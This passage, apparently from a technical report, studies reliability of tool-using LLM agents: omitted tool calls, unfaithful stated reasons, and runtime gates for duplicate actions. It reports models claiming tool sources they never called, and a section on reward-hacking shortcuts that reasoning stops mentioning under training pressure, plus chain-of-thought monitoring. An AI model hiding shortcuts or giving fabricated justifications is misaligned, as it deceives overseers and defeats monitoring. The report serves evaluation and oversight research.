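The final answer may not reveal that a specialist was left out. Soni found that two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on tasks that required a tool, but some of their answers named a tool as their source and gave plausible values. Mistral's result may be partly due to software that failed to recognise its calls.

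Whoever relies on the work then has to detect the omission. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models in public-service scenarios and identified omitted work as a near-term risk, along with documents that contradict the records. Models given discretion read the records but did not act on them, while models given instructions acted without reading them. If a run writes nothing, a staff member has to notice that the work is missing.

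### A welding monitor with a computed answer key

Battery makers connect parts of lithium-ion batteries with ultrasonic welding, in which a metal horn vibrates about 20,000 times a second against clamped pieces of metal until they join. The horn wears down over many welds, and workers rely on sensors because they cannot easily see the wear. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could answer questions using an existing monitoring system.

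The system records four signals during each weld: the horn's power, its displacement, high-frequency waves in the material and sound from a microphone. It splits each signal into 13 levels of detail and calculates 12 statistics for each level, which gives 624 numbers. One neural network uses these numbers to label the welding tool as new, worn or damaged. Another labels the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

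The researchers wrapped this system in ten tools without changing it. One tool loads a weld, six read information about the loaded weld, and three search or read files. The six reading tools do not take a weld number and always act on the weld the hub loaded last, so the hub has to keep track of which weld that is.

The testing software calculated the right answer to each question by running the same monitoring system and applying the question's rule to its output. It then checked whether the hub's final answer matched exactly. No person or language model judged the answers.

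This method separates the hub's errors from the specialists'. The surface network was right only 56.8% of the time under tool conditions left out of its training, but the answer key contained the same mistakes, so they did not lower the hub's score. A wrong answer therefore meant that the hub had gathered or combined the readings badly. The method cannot detect an error in the monitoring system itself.

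Five of the six main tasks used the same eight welds, listed in this order: 12798, 12810, 12855, 12891, 12915, 12923, 12938 and 12970. The sixth compared two welds. Six models tried each task three times in July 2026.

| Task | Right answer | Correct attempts, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the welds for which the tool network's confidence is below 0.99 | 0 | 18 |
| Find the sensor that differs most between two welds | Microphone | 17 |
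| Find the weld with the largest displacement signal | 12915 | 15 |
| Find the first weld in the list that the tool network does not label new | 12891 | 14 |
| Find the weld with the highest probability of a worn tool | 12891 | 13 |
| Find the weld with the highest confidence in its surface label | 12798 | 13 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were each correct on all 18 attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini was correct on 17, GPT-4.1-mini on 12 and GPT-4.1 on 7 (39%). All six models had correctly answered the baseline questions about a single weld, so the errors began when they had to cover several welds.

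### Fifteen failures in 72 attempts

Ajenifujah and colleagues then reran the tasks with fuller logs and examined every failure on the last four tasks in the table. Of the 72 attempts, 15 failed. In ten of them, the hub never obtained the reading that decided the answer. In four, it had that reading but combined the results wrongly. In one, it invented arguments for a tool.

The ten cases of incomplete coverage appear to be unjustified omissions, because the task needed the readings and the tools for getting them worked. An attempt that ran out of calls would be an exception, but the limits of 60 calls and 40 turns were generous.

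The tool that summarises a weld's sensor readings takes no arguments, but the hub, o4-mini, passed it made-up sensor values in seven of its eight calls. The software rejected all seven with an error message. The hub therefore had a real summary of only one weld, but it still named a weld as the one with the largest signal. A check that only counted attempted calls would not have detected the missing summaries.

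Ten omissions in 72 attempts may be an undercount, because the researchers examined only wrong answers. They do not report how many of the 57 correct attempts also skipped a weld that the task required. In the counting task, for example, the right answer is zero, so a hub that read only one weld, saw high confidence and answered "0" would get full credit. All 18 attempts at this task were correct, so the audit left it out.

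### Eight loads and one reading

GPT-4.1 made the same error in all three audited attempts to find the first weld that was not labelled new:

1. It requested all eight loads before reading anything. Each load replaced the previous one, so only the last weld, 12970, stayed loaded.
2. It called the tool network once and received the label for 12970.
3. It answered 12798, the first weld in the list. The right answer was 12891, the fourth.

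The hub needed the labels of the first four welds and obtained none of them. It had used 9 of its 60 calls and 3 of its 40 turns, so it had not reached either limit. Someone skimming the trace could easily miss the problem, because all eight weld numbers appear in it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also left welds unread on this task, but for a valid reason. It loaded and labelled the welds one at a time and stopped at 12891 because the other four could not change which weld came first.

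Ajenifujah and colleagues do not explain why GPT-4.1 chose the first weld, but their figures suggest a reason. Five of the eight welds have a probability of wear very close to 1. The network labels the first three welds new, so those five must be the last five. Weld 12970 is one of them, so the hub's only reading was "worn". If the hub applied that label to the whole list, it would conclude that none of the welds was new, which would make the first one the answer.

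The same mix-up could explain wrong answers about the most worn weld. If a hub loaded all eight welds before taking any readings, all eight readings would be the same. That would look like a tie, and the prompt instructed the hub to settle ties by choosing the first weld listed.

In nine of the 15 failures, all from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the hub made eight loads in a row and then named the first weld as its answer. Five of these were cases of incomplete coverage. In the other four, the hub had obtained the winning value but still named the first weld. On the surface task, the first weld happens to be the right answer, so the same mistake would have earned full credit there.

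### One call at a time

In October 2026, the researchers switched off parallel calls for GPT-4.1, so that each turn could contain only one call. It then answered correctly in all 60 attempts, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting.

GPT-4.1 was therefore capable of every task. It failed because it tended to load welds in bulk and the tools stored only the last one. The Claude models had the same tools and made no errors in the main test, so the interface alone does not explain the failures. A company that saw only the 39% score might have replaced the model when changing one setting would have been enough.

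The result covers only GPT-4.1 and does not show which part of the interface matters most. If every reading tool took a weld number, the hub might be able to make parallel calls safely, because no reading would depend on an earlier load. Ajenifujah and colleagues are now testing this design.

Working one call at a time takes more time and tokens, because each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. In a larger test with reworded prompts, GPT-4.1 under its default setting took 12.3 seconds and used about 22,500 input tokens per task. Sonnet 4.6, which was far more accurate, took 41.0 seconds and used about 70,100. A technician can probably wait 41 seconds for an answer, but in the worst case ENWAR 3.0's hub does not have time for even two separate steps.

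Another option is to have the model write a short program that makes all the calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested this, scoring separately whether the model issued every required call and whether it combined the results correctly. On 32 tasks with parallel calls, GPT-4.1 issued all the required calls 90.6% of the time and was the only model that did worse with programs than with ordinary calls. The programs generally covered the required calls well but combined the results less reliably, so fixing omissions this way could leave other errors in place.

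### How far the welding results reach

The two GPT-4.1 models account for 13 of the 15 audited failures, in 24 attempts. The other four models failed 2 of 48 attempts. OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 models in April 2025, so their failure rate is a poor guide to current hubs. But age doesn't fully explain that rate, since o4-mini came out the same month and did much better.

The gap persisted when the researchers rewrote three of the tasks in nine ways each, from a bare instruction to a long story with a distracting detail. The GPT-4.1 models were right in 63.0% of these attempts and the other four models in 92.9%. Longer prompts did not steadily reduce accuracy. Opus 4.7 made nine errors, none caused by a missing call. All nine were on the question about the most worn weld, where it treated a difference of about 0.0000000026 as breaking a tie.

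Ajenifujah and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested one manufacturing process, one monitoring system, one tool design, and models from two companies, with three attempts per condition in the main tests. The questions all have exact answers that a short program could compute, whereas much of an engineer's work does not. Companies also change the models they host, so a model with the same name may give different results later.

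### Skipped lookups in written procedures

A written procedure can also determine which calls a task needs. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) built 285 tasks from manuals in six domains, including hardware purchasing, airline cabin safety and customer service. A language model turned the rules for each task into checks on the trace. These checks required some calls, forbade others and set their order. The model also wrote a separate description of how the procedure works, and a logic solver searched for contradictions between the description and the checks. The researchers inspected the remaining tasks by hand.

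Six models attempted each task five times. Their traces failed 10,895 checks.

| Why the check failed | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 58% |
| The model made a forbidden call | 20% |
| A call on which an ordering rule depends was missing | 18% |
| The calls were in the wrong order | 2% |
| None of several acceptable options was present | 1% |

Missing calls make up about three quarters of failed checks, while calls in the wrong order are rare. These shares don't measure how likely a model is to skip a call, and one omission can fail several checks. In a task about an unruly airline passenger, one check requires the crew's agent to notify the captain, and two more require it to do so before other steps. An agent that never notified the captain would probably fail all three.

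The checks also count a call as missing if the model made it with the wrong arguments. A list of required calls can itself contain mistakes. One check required a diabetic patient in a medical game to receive cookies, although the game's manual also allowed cake or yogurt. Anand and colleagues corrected this and similar errors before the test.

Most of the commonly skipped calls were lookups that should have come before an action. Checks that a model had looked up a product's details failed 615 times, and checks that it had looked up stock failed 449 times. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed and left it unchanged in all five attempts. Qwen3 and Gemma 4, with about 8 billion parameters each, looked up the order and immediately tried to change it, also in all five attempts.

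The order's record normally includes its status, so the smaller models may have had this decisive fact and ignored it. In other cases, they acted before looking anything up. Gemma 4 did so in 66.3% of its attempts at cabin-safety tasks, and Qwen3.6 did in 38.1%. On the airline customer-service tasks, the rates were 15.5% for Gemma 4 and zero for Qwen3.6.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a different problem. In 21% of its failed cabin-safety attempts, it wrote a reply without making any calls.

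### Calling too often and still missing calls

A model that often calls tools unnecessarily can still skip the ones a task requires. In Soni's test, Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 77.7% of the control tasks, which needed none, and failed to make a valid call in 24.2% of the tasks that needed one. Encouraging a hub to make more calls could therefore add unnecessary calls without preventing omissions, just as penalizing calls can remove necessary ones.

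Across the 19 models Soni tested, the share of skipped calls ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Skipping was the most common failure on the tool-required tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often disregarded the tool's result. Each task gave the model only one chance to call a tool, so some models might have recovered in a longer exchange.

### When the hub could do the work itself

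The first condition, that the task needed the call, is harder to apply when the hub has the same abilities as its specialists. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents that have different roles and permissions. The best of 12 models completed 62% of the 300 tasks. In one recurring failure, an agent never handed work to a colleague, although the prompt told it to. The researchers found examples in tasks that began with human resources, IT, customer support and engineering, but did not count them.

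Some of these missing handoffs were to a specialist in emails and meetings. The first agent also had email and calendar tools, so only the instruction made the handoff necessary.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a weaker standard of need in *MS-Eval*. Their hub can do the work itself or delegate parts of it to specialists, which are also language models, with narrower instructions and tools. They marked 89 tasks as needing delegation, because delegating should save time or keep the hub's context short, and 77 as not needing it.

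| Model | Did not delegate when the researchers recommended it | Delegated when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% |

The middle column does not measure how often a model left out a specialist without a valid reason. Kimi-K3 skipped half of the recommended delegations, yet its success rate was 10.2 percentage points higher with specialists available than when it worked alone, and it cost $0.40 less per task. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated in nearly every task, but it solved fewer tasks than it did alone and cost $4.20 more per task.

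Following the recommendations was not clearly better than working alone. With the researchers' recommended plan in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved about as many tasks as it did alone and needed fewer steps, but its successful runs cost about three times as much. If a hub does such work well by itself, that is a valid reason not to delegate.

The way the specialists were described strongly affected how often the hub used them. With general descriptions, such as "explorer" and "coder", DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not delegate in 52.8% of the tasks where the researchers recommended it. With specific descriptions, such as "financial market analyst", this fell to 16.8%, but delegation in the other tasks rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. The specific descriptions made the model more likely to delegate in both kinds of task, but no better at telling them apart.

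## Whether the stated reason explains the decision

The reason a hub gives for an override or an omission can be sensible and still have had little to do with its choice.

### Agreement, truth and faithfulness

A justification agrees with the action if it describes what the hub did. It is true if the facts it cites are correct. It is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. In the orchard plan, the claim about the schedule did not agree with the action, and the claim about the pumps was false.

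A justification can agree with the action and cite true facts but still be unfaithful. In Yin's door task, the order of the tools in the menu seemed to affect whether the model inspected a key before opening the door. Yin picked two cases where the model's first step had changed with the order, and asked the model to explain each of the four first steps twice.

When the model had opened the door directly, it cited the list of keys. That reason fits the action, since the list did show that the key worked. But the model had the same list when the tools were in the other order, and it inspected a key first. The list therefore cannot explain the difference between the two sessions. When the model had inspected first, it cited caution. None of the eight replies mentioned the order of the tools.

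This is a small sample from one model, and Yin chose the cases after seeing the results. In one case, the order had the opposite of its usual effect, so chance may have played a part. If it did, the stated reasons would still not explain the difference.

### Testing each property

| Property | What a tester compares | How |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The action described and the trace | Ordinary code |
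| Truth | The facts cited and the specialists' results or other records | Code for numbers and flags, a person for the rest |
| Faithfulness | The hub's choices with and without the supposed cause | Repeated runs with changed inputs, or experiments inside the model |

ENWAR 3.0's measure of reasoning correctness can detect a wrong beam or a false claim about a sensor, but it cannot test faithfulness because the reference answers don't show what influenced the hub.

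*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes a way to test part of a stated reason. The tester adds a decoy tool with one specific flaw, such as outdated data, a misleading name or a required password the model does not have. Suppose a hub says it chose a forecaster because its data were the most recent. If the hub picks a decoy with outdated data instead, it was not taking the data's age into account. If it avoids the decoy, the stated reason could be right, but something else might still have decided the original choice.

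Testers can also remove the evidence a model should need. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents sometimes acted when the decisive evidence was missing. They reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to the missing evidence alone.

Some causes of a tool call are unlikely to appear in any justification for it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces tool calls partly to a default tendency that the prompt's general set-up creates and the content of a request can suppress. A hub that called a forecaster partly because of this tendency would probably still write that it needed a forecast.

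### An explanation that comes after the action

ENWAR 3.0's hub chooses its control action within one 300 ms interval, but Nazar and colleagues report that its written explanation takes 2.17 seconds with the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.08 seconds with the largest ones. The explanation therefore takes seven to ten intervals, and the system makes several newer decisions before it is ready. To explain every decision, even the smallest hub would have to generate about eight explanations at once.

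*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts two ways of combining a decision with written reasoning. If x is what the model observes, r its reasoning and d its decision, they are:

Think, then act: P(r | x) × P(d | x, r)

Decide, then explain: P(d | x) × P(r | x, d)

When a model writes its reasoning before it decides, it reads that reasoning as it decides, so an error there can change the decision. An explanation written after the decision has no effect on it. ENWAR's control path decides before explaining because the hub has no time to write a full explanation first.

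An explanation written after the action can still be accurate and help someone audit the decision, but it comes too late to stop the action. It might affect later actions, because Nazar and colleagues also use this slower step to update the system's long-term memory. If a false reason entered that memory, the hub could rely on it in a similar scene.

In the orchard, by contrast, the grower has hours to read the reasons and change the plan.

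### What a reward for clear reasons improves

The priming rubric scores the hub's decisions and its explanation together, so revising the prompt could improve either one. On the road, the hub makes its calls before writing its explanation, so a better-written explanation cannot improve those calls, although the revised prompt might.

The designers could separate the two effects by having people score the calls made on new scenes before and after priming, without seeing the explanations. They could also show scorers the same calls with a plain explanation and a polished one. Any difference in the scores would be due to the writing.

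Agents can give better-sounding reasons without making better choices. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to resist a temptation over several turns, with deliberation either optional or mandatory. When it was mandatory, impulse or craving fell from 39.4% to 35.6% of the reasons for failures, while weighing costs and benefits rose from 32.6% to 36.1%. But the odds of failure were 10% higher with mandatory deliberation, so a designer who read only the reasons might have wrongly thought the agents were improving. The effect is small, and resisting temptation is a different task from choosing specialists.

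### Judging a source useless and using it again

A model can also make a correct judgement and then not act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a search tool and up to eight actions to answer questions that required two facts. In some runs the tool failed and returned only paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. They left this exchange out of the original conversation, so it could not affect what the model did next.

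The models whose judgements the researchers recorded called the failed tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models still kept searching, and each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them on its own. When the software forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

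Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models kept going because they expected the next search to succeed. They asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points.

To find out whether useless results influenced stopping at all, they compared runs at the same step:

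Δ = P(answers, if it judged every result useless) − P(answers, if it judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful)

Δ should be positive for a model that stops because useless results have piled up, and it is zero for one that always stops at a fixed step. In the four open models, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can be sensible, since a model that found something useful earlier may be ready to answer. But when the researchers separated out that effect for the three smaller models, each further useless result still lowered the chance of an answer by 1 to 2 percentage points.

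Showing these three models a running count of their useless results did not cause them to stop. When the researchers told them how many actions they had, the models gave more than half of their answers on a failing source at the last action. Doubling the limit from eight to sixteen moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

Such a model could write, "I stopped searching because the results were useless." The results were useless, but the deadline determined when it stopped.

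Claude Sonnet 5 did better. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to stop when the tool had been failing for longer. But it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have applied. Real tools also fail in less obvious ways than by returning unrelated paragraphs. When the failed results were on topic, the models recognised the failures less often, but most still kept searching after five results they had judged useless.

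### Needing a tool and not calling it

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines the earlier decision of whether to call a tool at all. The researchers had four models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. They counted a question as needing a tool for a given model if that model got it wrong at least once. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

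| Model | Arithmetic: needed call missing | Arithmetic: needless call | Factual: needed call missing | Factual: needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

Decisions were wrong on 26.5% to 54.0% of all arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of all factual questions. The standard is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool.

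The researchers then trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside the network. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other predicted whether it would call one. In the two models they traced in detail, most wrong decisions came when the first probe was right about whether a tool was needed but the model did not act accordingly. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns at the point where the model starts its reply.

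Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" may be too strong. They trained the probe on the right answers, so it shows that the network contains information about whether a call is needed, not that the model normally uses it. Still, when software used the first probe to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions in arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

They also asked each model, before it answered, whether it needed a tool. The yes-or-no replies poorly predicted the actual need, but the models usually acted in line with them. Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" to all 817 factual questions and then never called the tool, so its judgements and actions agreed perfectly. But by the researchers' measure, it needed the tool on 228 of those questions. It missed all 228 of these calls, up from 130 without the extra question.

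On 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems, asking first changed whether the models called a tool. Requiring a hub to give its reason before each call may therefore change the calls as well as explain them. The reasons and calls will probably agree more often, but mainly because the model sticks to what it has just written.

### Does the decision come before the reasoning?

Many current models write out long reasoning before they act, which could make their stated reasons more faithful. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had already decided to call a tool before they wrote anything. A probe predicted the decision from the network's internal state before the first word of reasoning. It scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its early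 predictions matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

An accurate prediction does not prove that the model has already decided. If a user asks for the weather and the menu has a weather tool, anyone could predict a call. The researchers therefore altered the numbers inside the network to push the model towards or away from a call. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether the push was towards or away from a call. Altering the numbers in an unrelated direction reversed none.

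When researchers pushed a model towards a different decision, its written reasoning often defended that decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it could not play music. After the researchers pushed it towards calling the tool, it turned the volume up to 100. It reasoned that setting the volume must be the right action and did not mention the push that had caused the decision.

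*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in a model trained to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Through most of the model's reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's score then rose sharply near the end, to 0.976. When the same model answered without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything, while the text-only classifier scored 0.621. So reasoning can shape a decision, at least in a model trained for it, but each hub would have to be tested to see whether it does so there.

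### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents Google's safety work on its new model, describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was not part of any production model.

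Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

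If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned roughly 89 of the first 100, but only roughly 80 of the 126. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when training does not penalise the reasoning itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a common added term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem.

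Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Cheng (2026) quotes Google's figures and notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. The more control a model has, the weaker the absence of a suspicious sentence is as evidence that nothing is wrong, though having this control does not mean that a model hides its reasons.

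### Can an imperfect reason still help?

A reviewer might still want the stated reasons, because even an incomplete one can point to an error. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) provides good evidence for this. One language model looked for shortcuts in another's coding work, and reading the other model's reasoning could be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way.

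Zhang and colleagues found that models' remarks about useless results did not lead the models to stop. The researchers wrote a program that searched the model's reasoning for such remarks and made the model answer after five in a row. For Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, the success rate stayed within 1 percentage point of the rate for a version that asked the model for a judgement after every result. A statement can therefore be useful to a reviewer even if it did not influence the model's action.

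The program did not help Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely commented on its results. The remarks were not essential for the other models either, because a simple check of how many words each result shared with the question worked about as well as the models' own judgements. Where such a check exists, a written reason may add little.

Google's figures show how this benefit can shrink. A reviewer who caught every admitted shortcut and no others would have caught 89 of every 100 at the start of the run and 64 at the end, so the number missed would have more than tripled. A model's reasons are most useful to a reviewer when nothing has rewarded the model for making them look good.

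ENWAR's priming does reward the hub for its reasons, but a few prompt revisions apply much less pressure than Google's run did. *CoT Monitoring* found that, with light training pressure, including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward could even produce better-behaved agents. Priming might therefore do little harm to the reasons, but nobody has measured its effect on their faithfulness.

The reviewer also needs something to check the reason against. In the orchard, a reviewer who read "both pumps are ready" could check the trace and find the missing call, but would be reassured if they had no trace. Researchers could test this directly by giving three groups of reviewers the same set of plans, half of them with planted errors. One group would see only the reasons, another only the traces, and the third both. If the third group found no more errors than the second, the reasons would not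 be worth reading.

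## Checks made while the system is running

Comparing the orchard plan with its trace would have revealed the missing pump check, but the grower needs that comparison before the frost arrives. A gate can make it automatically and reject any plan that fails a test. The hub has to submit its calls, its choice and its reasons in separate fields, because ordinary code cannot reliably interpret prose.

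### A gate with four tests

In the pseudocode below, `excluded` lists the inputs the system must not use, `recommended` is the upstream policy's choice, and `required` lists the specialists the task needs. `plan.choice` is what the system will do, and `plan.stated_choice` is the recommendation in the hub's written judgement.

```text
check(plan, trace, excluded, recommended, required):
    seen = calls in trace that returned a valid result

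    for each call in plan.calls:
        # Test 1: no unexplained repeat
        if seen contains an identical call
           and its result is still current
           and call.reason is empty:
            refuse "unexplained repeat"
        add call to seen

    # Test 2: no use of an excluded input
    if plan.calls, plan.choice or plan.stated_choice
       uses anything in excluded:
        refuse "excluded input"

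    if plan.is_final:
        # Test 3: agreement with the policy, or a logged reason
        if plan.choice differs from recommended
           and plan.override_reason is empty:
            refuse "unexplained override"

        # Test 4: every required specialist called
        if anything in required is missing from seen:
            refuse "missing specialist"

    accept
```

In the orchard, test 1 would block the 9:06 call to the forecaster, because the 9:05 forecast stays current until the hourly update. Test 3 would block the 3 a.m. start, which had no logged reason. Test 4 would block any final plan made without calling the pump monitor. No test checks the claim that both pumps are ready, but test 4 requires a call whose result would contradict it.

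Each test depends on information that someone has to supply, and each makes mistakes in both directions.

| Test | Information it needs | What it wrongly blocks | What it wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeats | The trace, and how long each result stays current | A new reading after a change that nobody recorded | A reworded call, or a repeat with "to be sure" as its reason |
| 2. Excluded inputs | The condition of each sensor, and the inputs of every specialist | The best remaining option when every sensor is impaired | A sensor fault that the classifier missed |
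| 3. Policy | The recommendation, and a field for the reason | A choice just as good as the recommended one | Agreement with a bad recommendation, or an override with a poor reason |
| 4. Required specialists | A list for each kind of task | A sensible early stop, or a plan made while a specialist is offline | A call with the wrong arguments, or a result that the hub then ignores |

Test 1 mostly saves the specialists' time. When Chen, Singh and colleagues blocked exact repeats, the success rate barely changed. Test 3 makes overrides visible but does not show whether they are wise. That depends on how well the hub identifies the policy's mistakes.

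Test 2 is only as reliable as the rule for excluding a sensor. In one ENWAR 3.0 scenario, sun glare degrades the camera by 31.0%, just above the 30% limit. Without the camera, the beam predictor is 83.0% accurate, compared with 88.5% for the best version that uses the camera. Those figures come from tests on ordinary data, so the camera version might do worse in glare, but ENWAR 3.0 does not report by how much.

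Test 4 needs the most work, because someone has to write the list and its exceptions. If the list had required labels for all eight welds, the test would have rejected Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct decision to stop at the fourth. The test should also count only calls that returned a valid result, which most of o4-mini's requests for sensor summaries in the welding study did not. If a plan includes calls that have not yet run, as ENWAR's does, the gate has to count them as if they will succeed.

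### Two rows of ENWAR's edge-case table

Nazar and colleagues list 13 scenarios with the working sensors, the system's stated judgement, its final action and the accuracy of the chosen models. They report that the action matched the judgement each time. In two rows, it did not:

| | LiDAR and GPS down | Camera and GPS down |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensors | Camera, radar | LiDAR, radar |
| Stated judgement | Use camera-radar | Use camera-GPS |
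| Action for the beam | Use camera-LiDAR | Use radar-LiDAR |
| Reported beam accuracy | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Model with that accuracy | Camera-LiDAR | Radar-LiDAR |
| Result of test 2 | Refuses the action | Refuses the stated judgement |

The judgement is sensible with LiDAR and GPS down, but the action relies on the failed LiDAR. The reported 85.6% is also the camera-LiDAR model's score, while the camera-radar model scores 84.2%. If the system took this action, it sent a predictor data from a failed sensor.

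When the camera and GPS are down, the action is right, but the judgement recommends using those two sensors. Its wording is identical to that of the judgement two rows earlier, where LiDAR and radar are down, so someone may have copied it by mistake. Both problems may be errors in the table rather than in the system, but a mechanical comparison finds them in either case.

Another row would pass all four tests despite containing a wrong number. When only the LiDAR is down, the action uses the camera-radar model, but the reported 84.9% is the accuracy of the model that also uses GPS. Catching this error requires also comparing the reported accuracy with the known accuracy of the chosen model.

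The table leaves out the policy's recommendations, so test 3 cannot run on it directly. But in the rain scenario, only the radar is degraded, as in the published priming session. In that session, the policy recommended camera, GPS and LiDAR for the beam, a combination that scores 88.5%. In the rain scenario, the system used camera and LiDAR without GPS, which scores 85.6%. If the policy always makes the same recommendation for the same four flags, the system overrode it in the rain scenario, and test 3 would require a reason.

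### What happens after a refusal

The orchard's hub has hours to revise a refused plan, but ENWAR 3.0 has only about 10 ms to spare in the worst case, so a second attempt by its hub would miss the deadline.

The designers would therefore need a default prepared in advance. The policy's recommended pair of models is an obvious candidate, since it is available long before the hub's plan. The default would also have to pass test 2, because the policy sometimes chooses a model that uses a degraded sensor. If a default is good enough to use after every refusal, it might also be good enough to use without the hub.

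### Repeats that act twice

The harm from a repeated call depends on what the call does. Running a blockage predictor twice wastes less than 60 milliseconds, but charging a customer's card twice takes their money, and nobody can take back a second email. Some commands are safe to repeat because they set a state. Telling the vehicle to use the second base station several times has the same effect as telling it once, whereas each repeat of a command to add ten minutes of watering adds another ten minutes.

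The danger is greatest after a timeout. Suppose a hub requests a $200 payment and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through but the reply was lost, or the request may still be queued and go through in five minutes. The hub receives the same error in each case. Test 1 would let it retry, because the trace contains no successful payment.

An idempotency key lets the payment service prevent a duplicate payment. The key is a label for one intended action, such as "invoice-1042", and the software sends it with every attempt at that action. The service acts on the first request with that label and returns the original result for any later one.

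If the service does not accept keys, the software can check whether the payment exists before trying again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) combined both methods in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear reply, their software waits, reads the service's records and resends the request only if the action is missing. They tested it on two simulated office tasks with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% of runs to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

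The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers instructed the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full method, so checking seems to provide most of the benefit.

The method's key combines the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If the software recalculates the key for a retry that falls in the next interval, the service will receive a new key and repeat the action. The printed loop also has a mistake. With the single retry that the researchers allowed, it resends the request and then returns "failure" without reading the reply.

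### When checking first is not enough

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services, including payments, email and software deployment. Li told the models to perform every action exactly once, planted faults in most runs, and kept a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. The table shows how often the models caused a duplicate action. It omits GPT-4.1, which did not complete the full set of runs.

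| Fault | What an immediate check would show | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply got lost | The completed action | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the service returned an error | The completed action | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still on its way | Nothing yet | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Two actions, but no error prompts a check | 74% | 75% |

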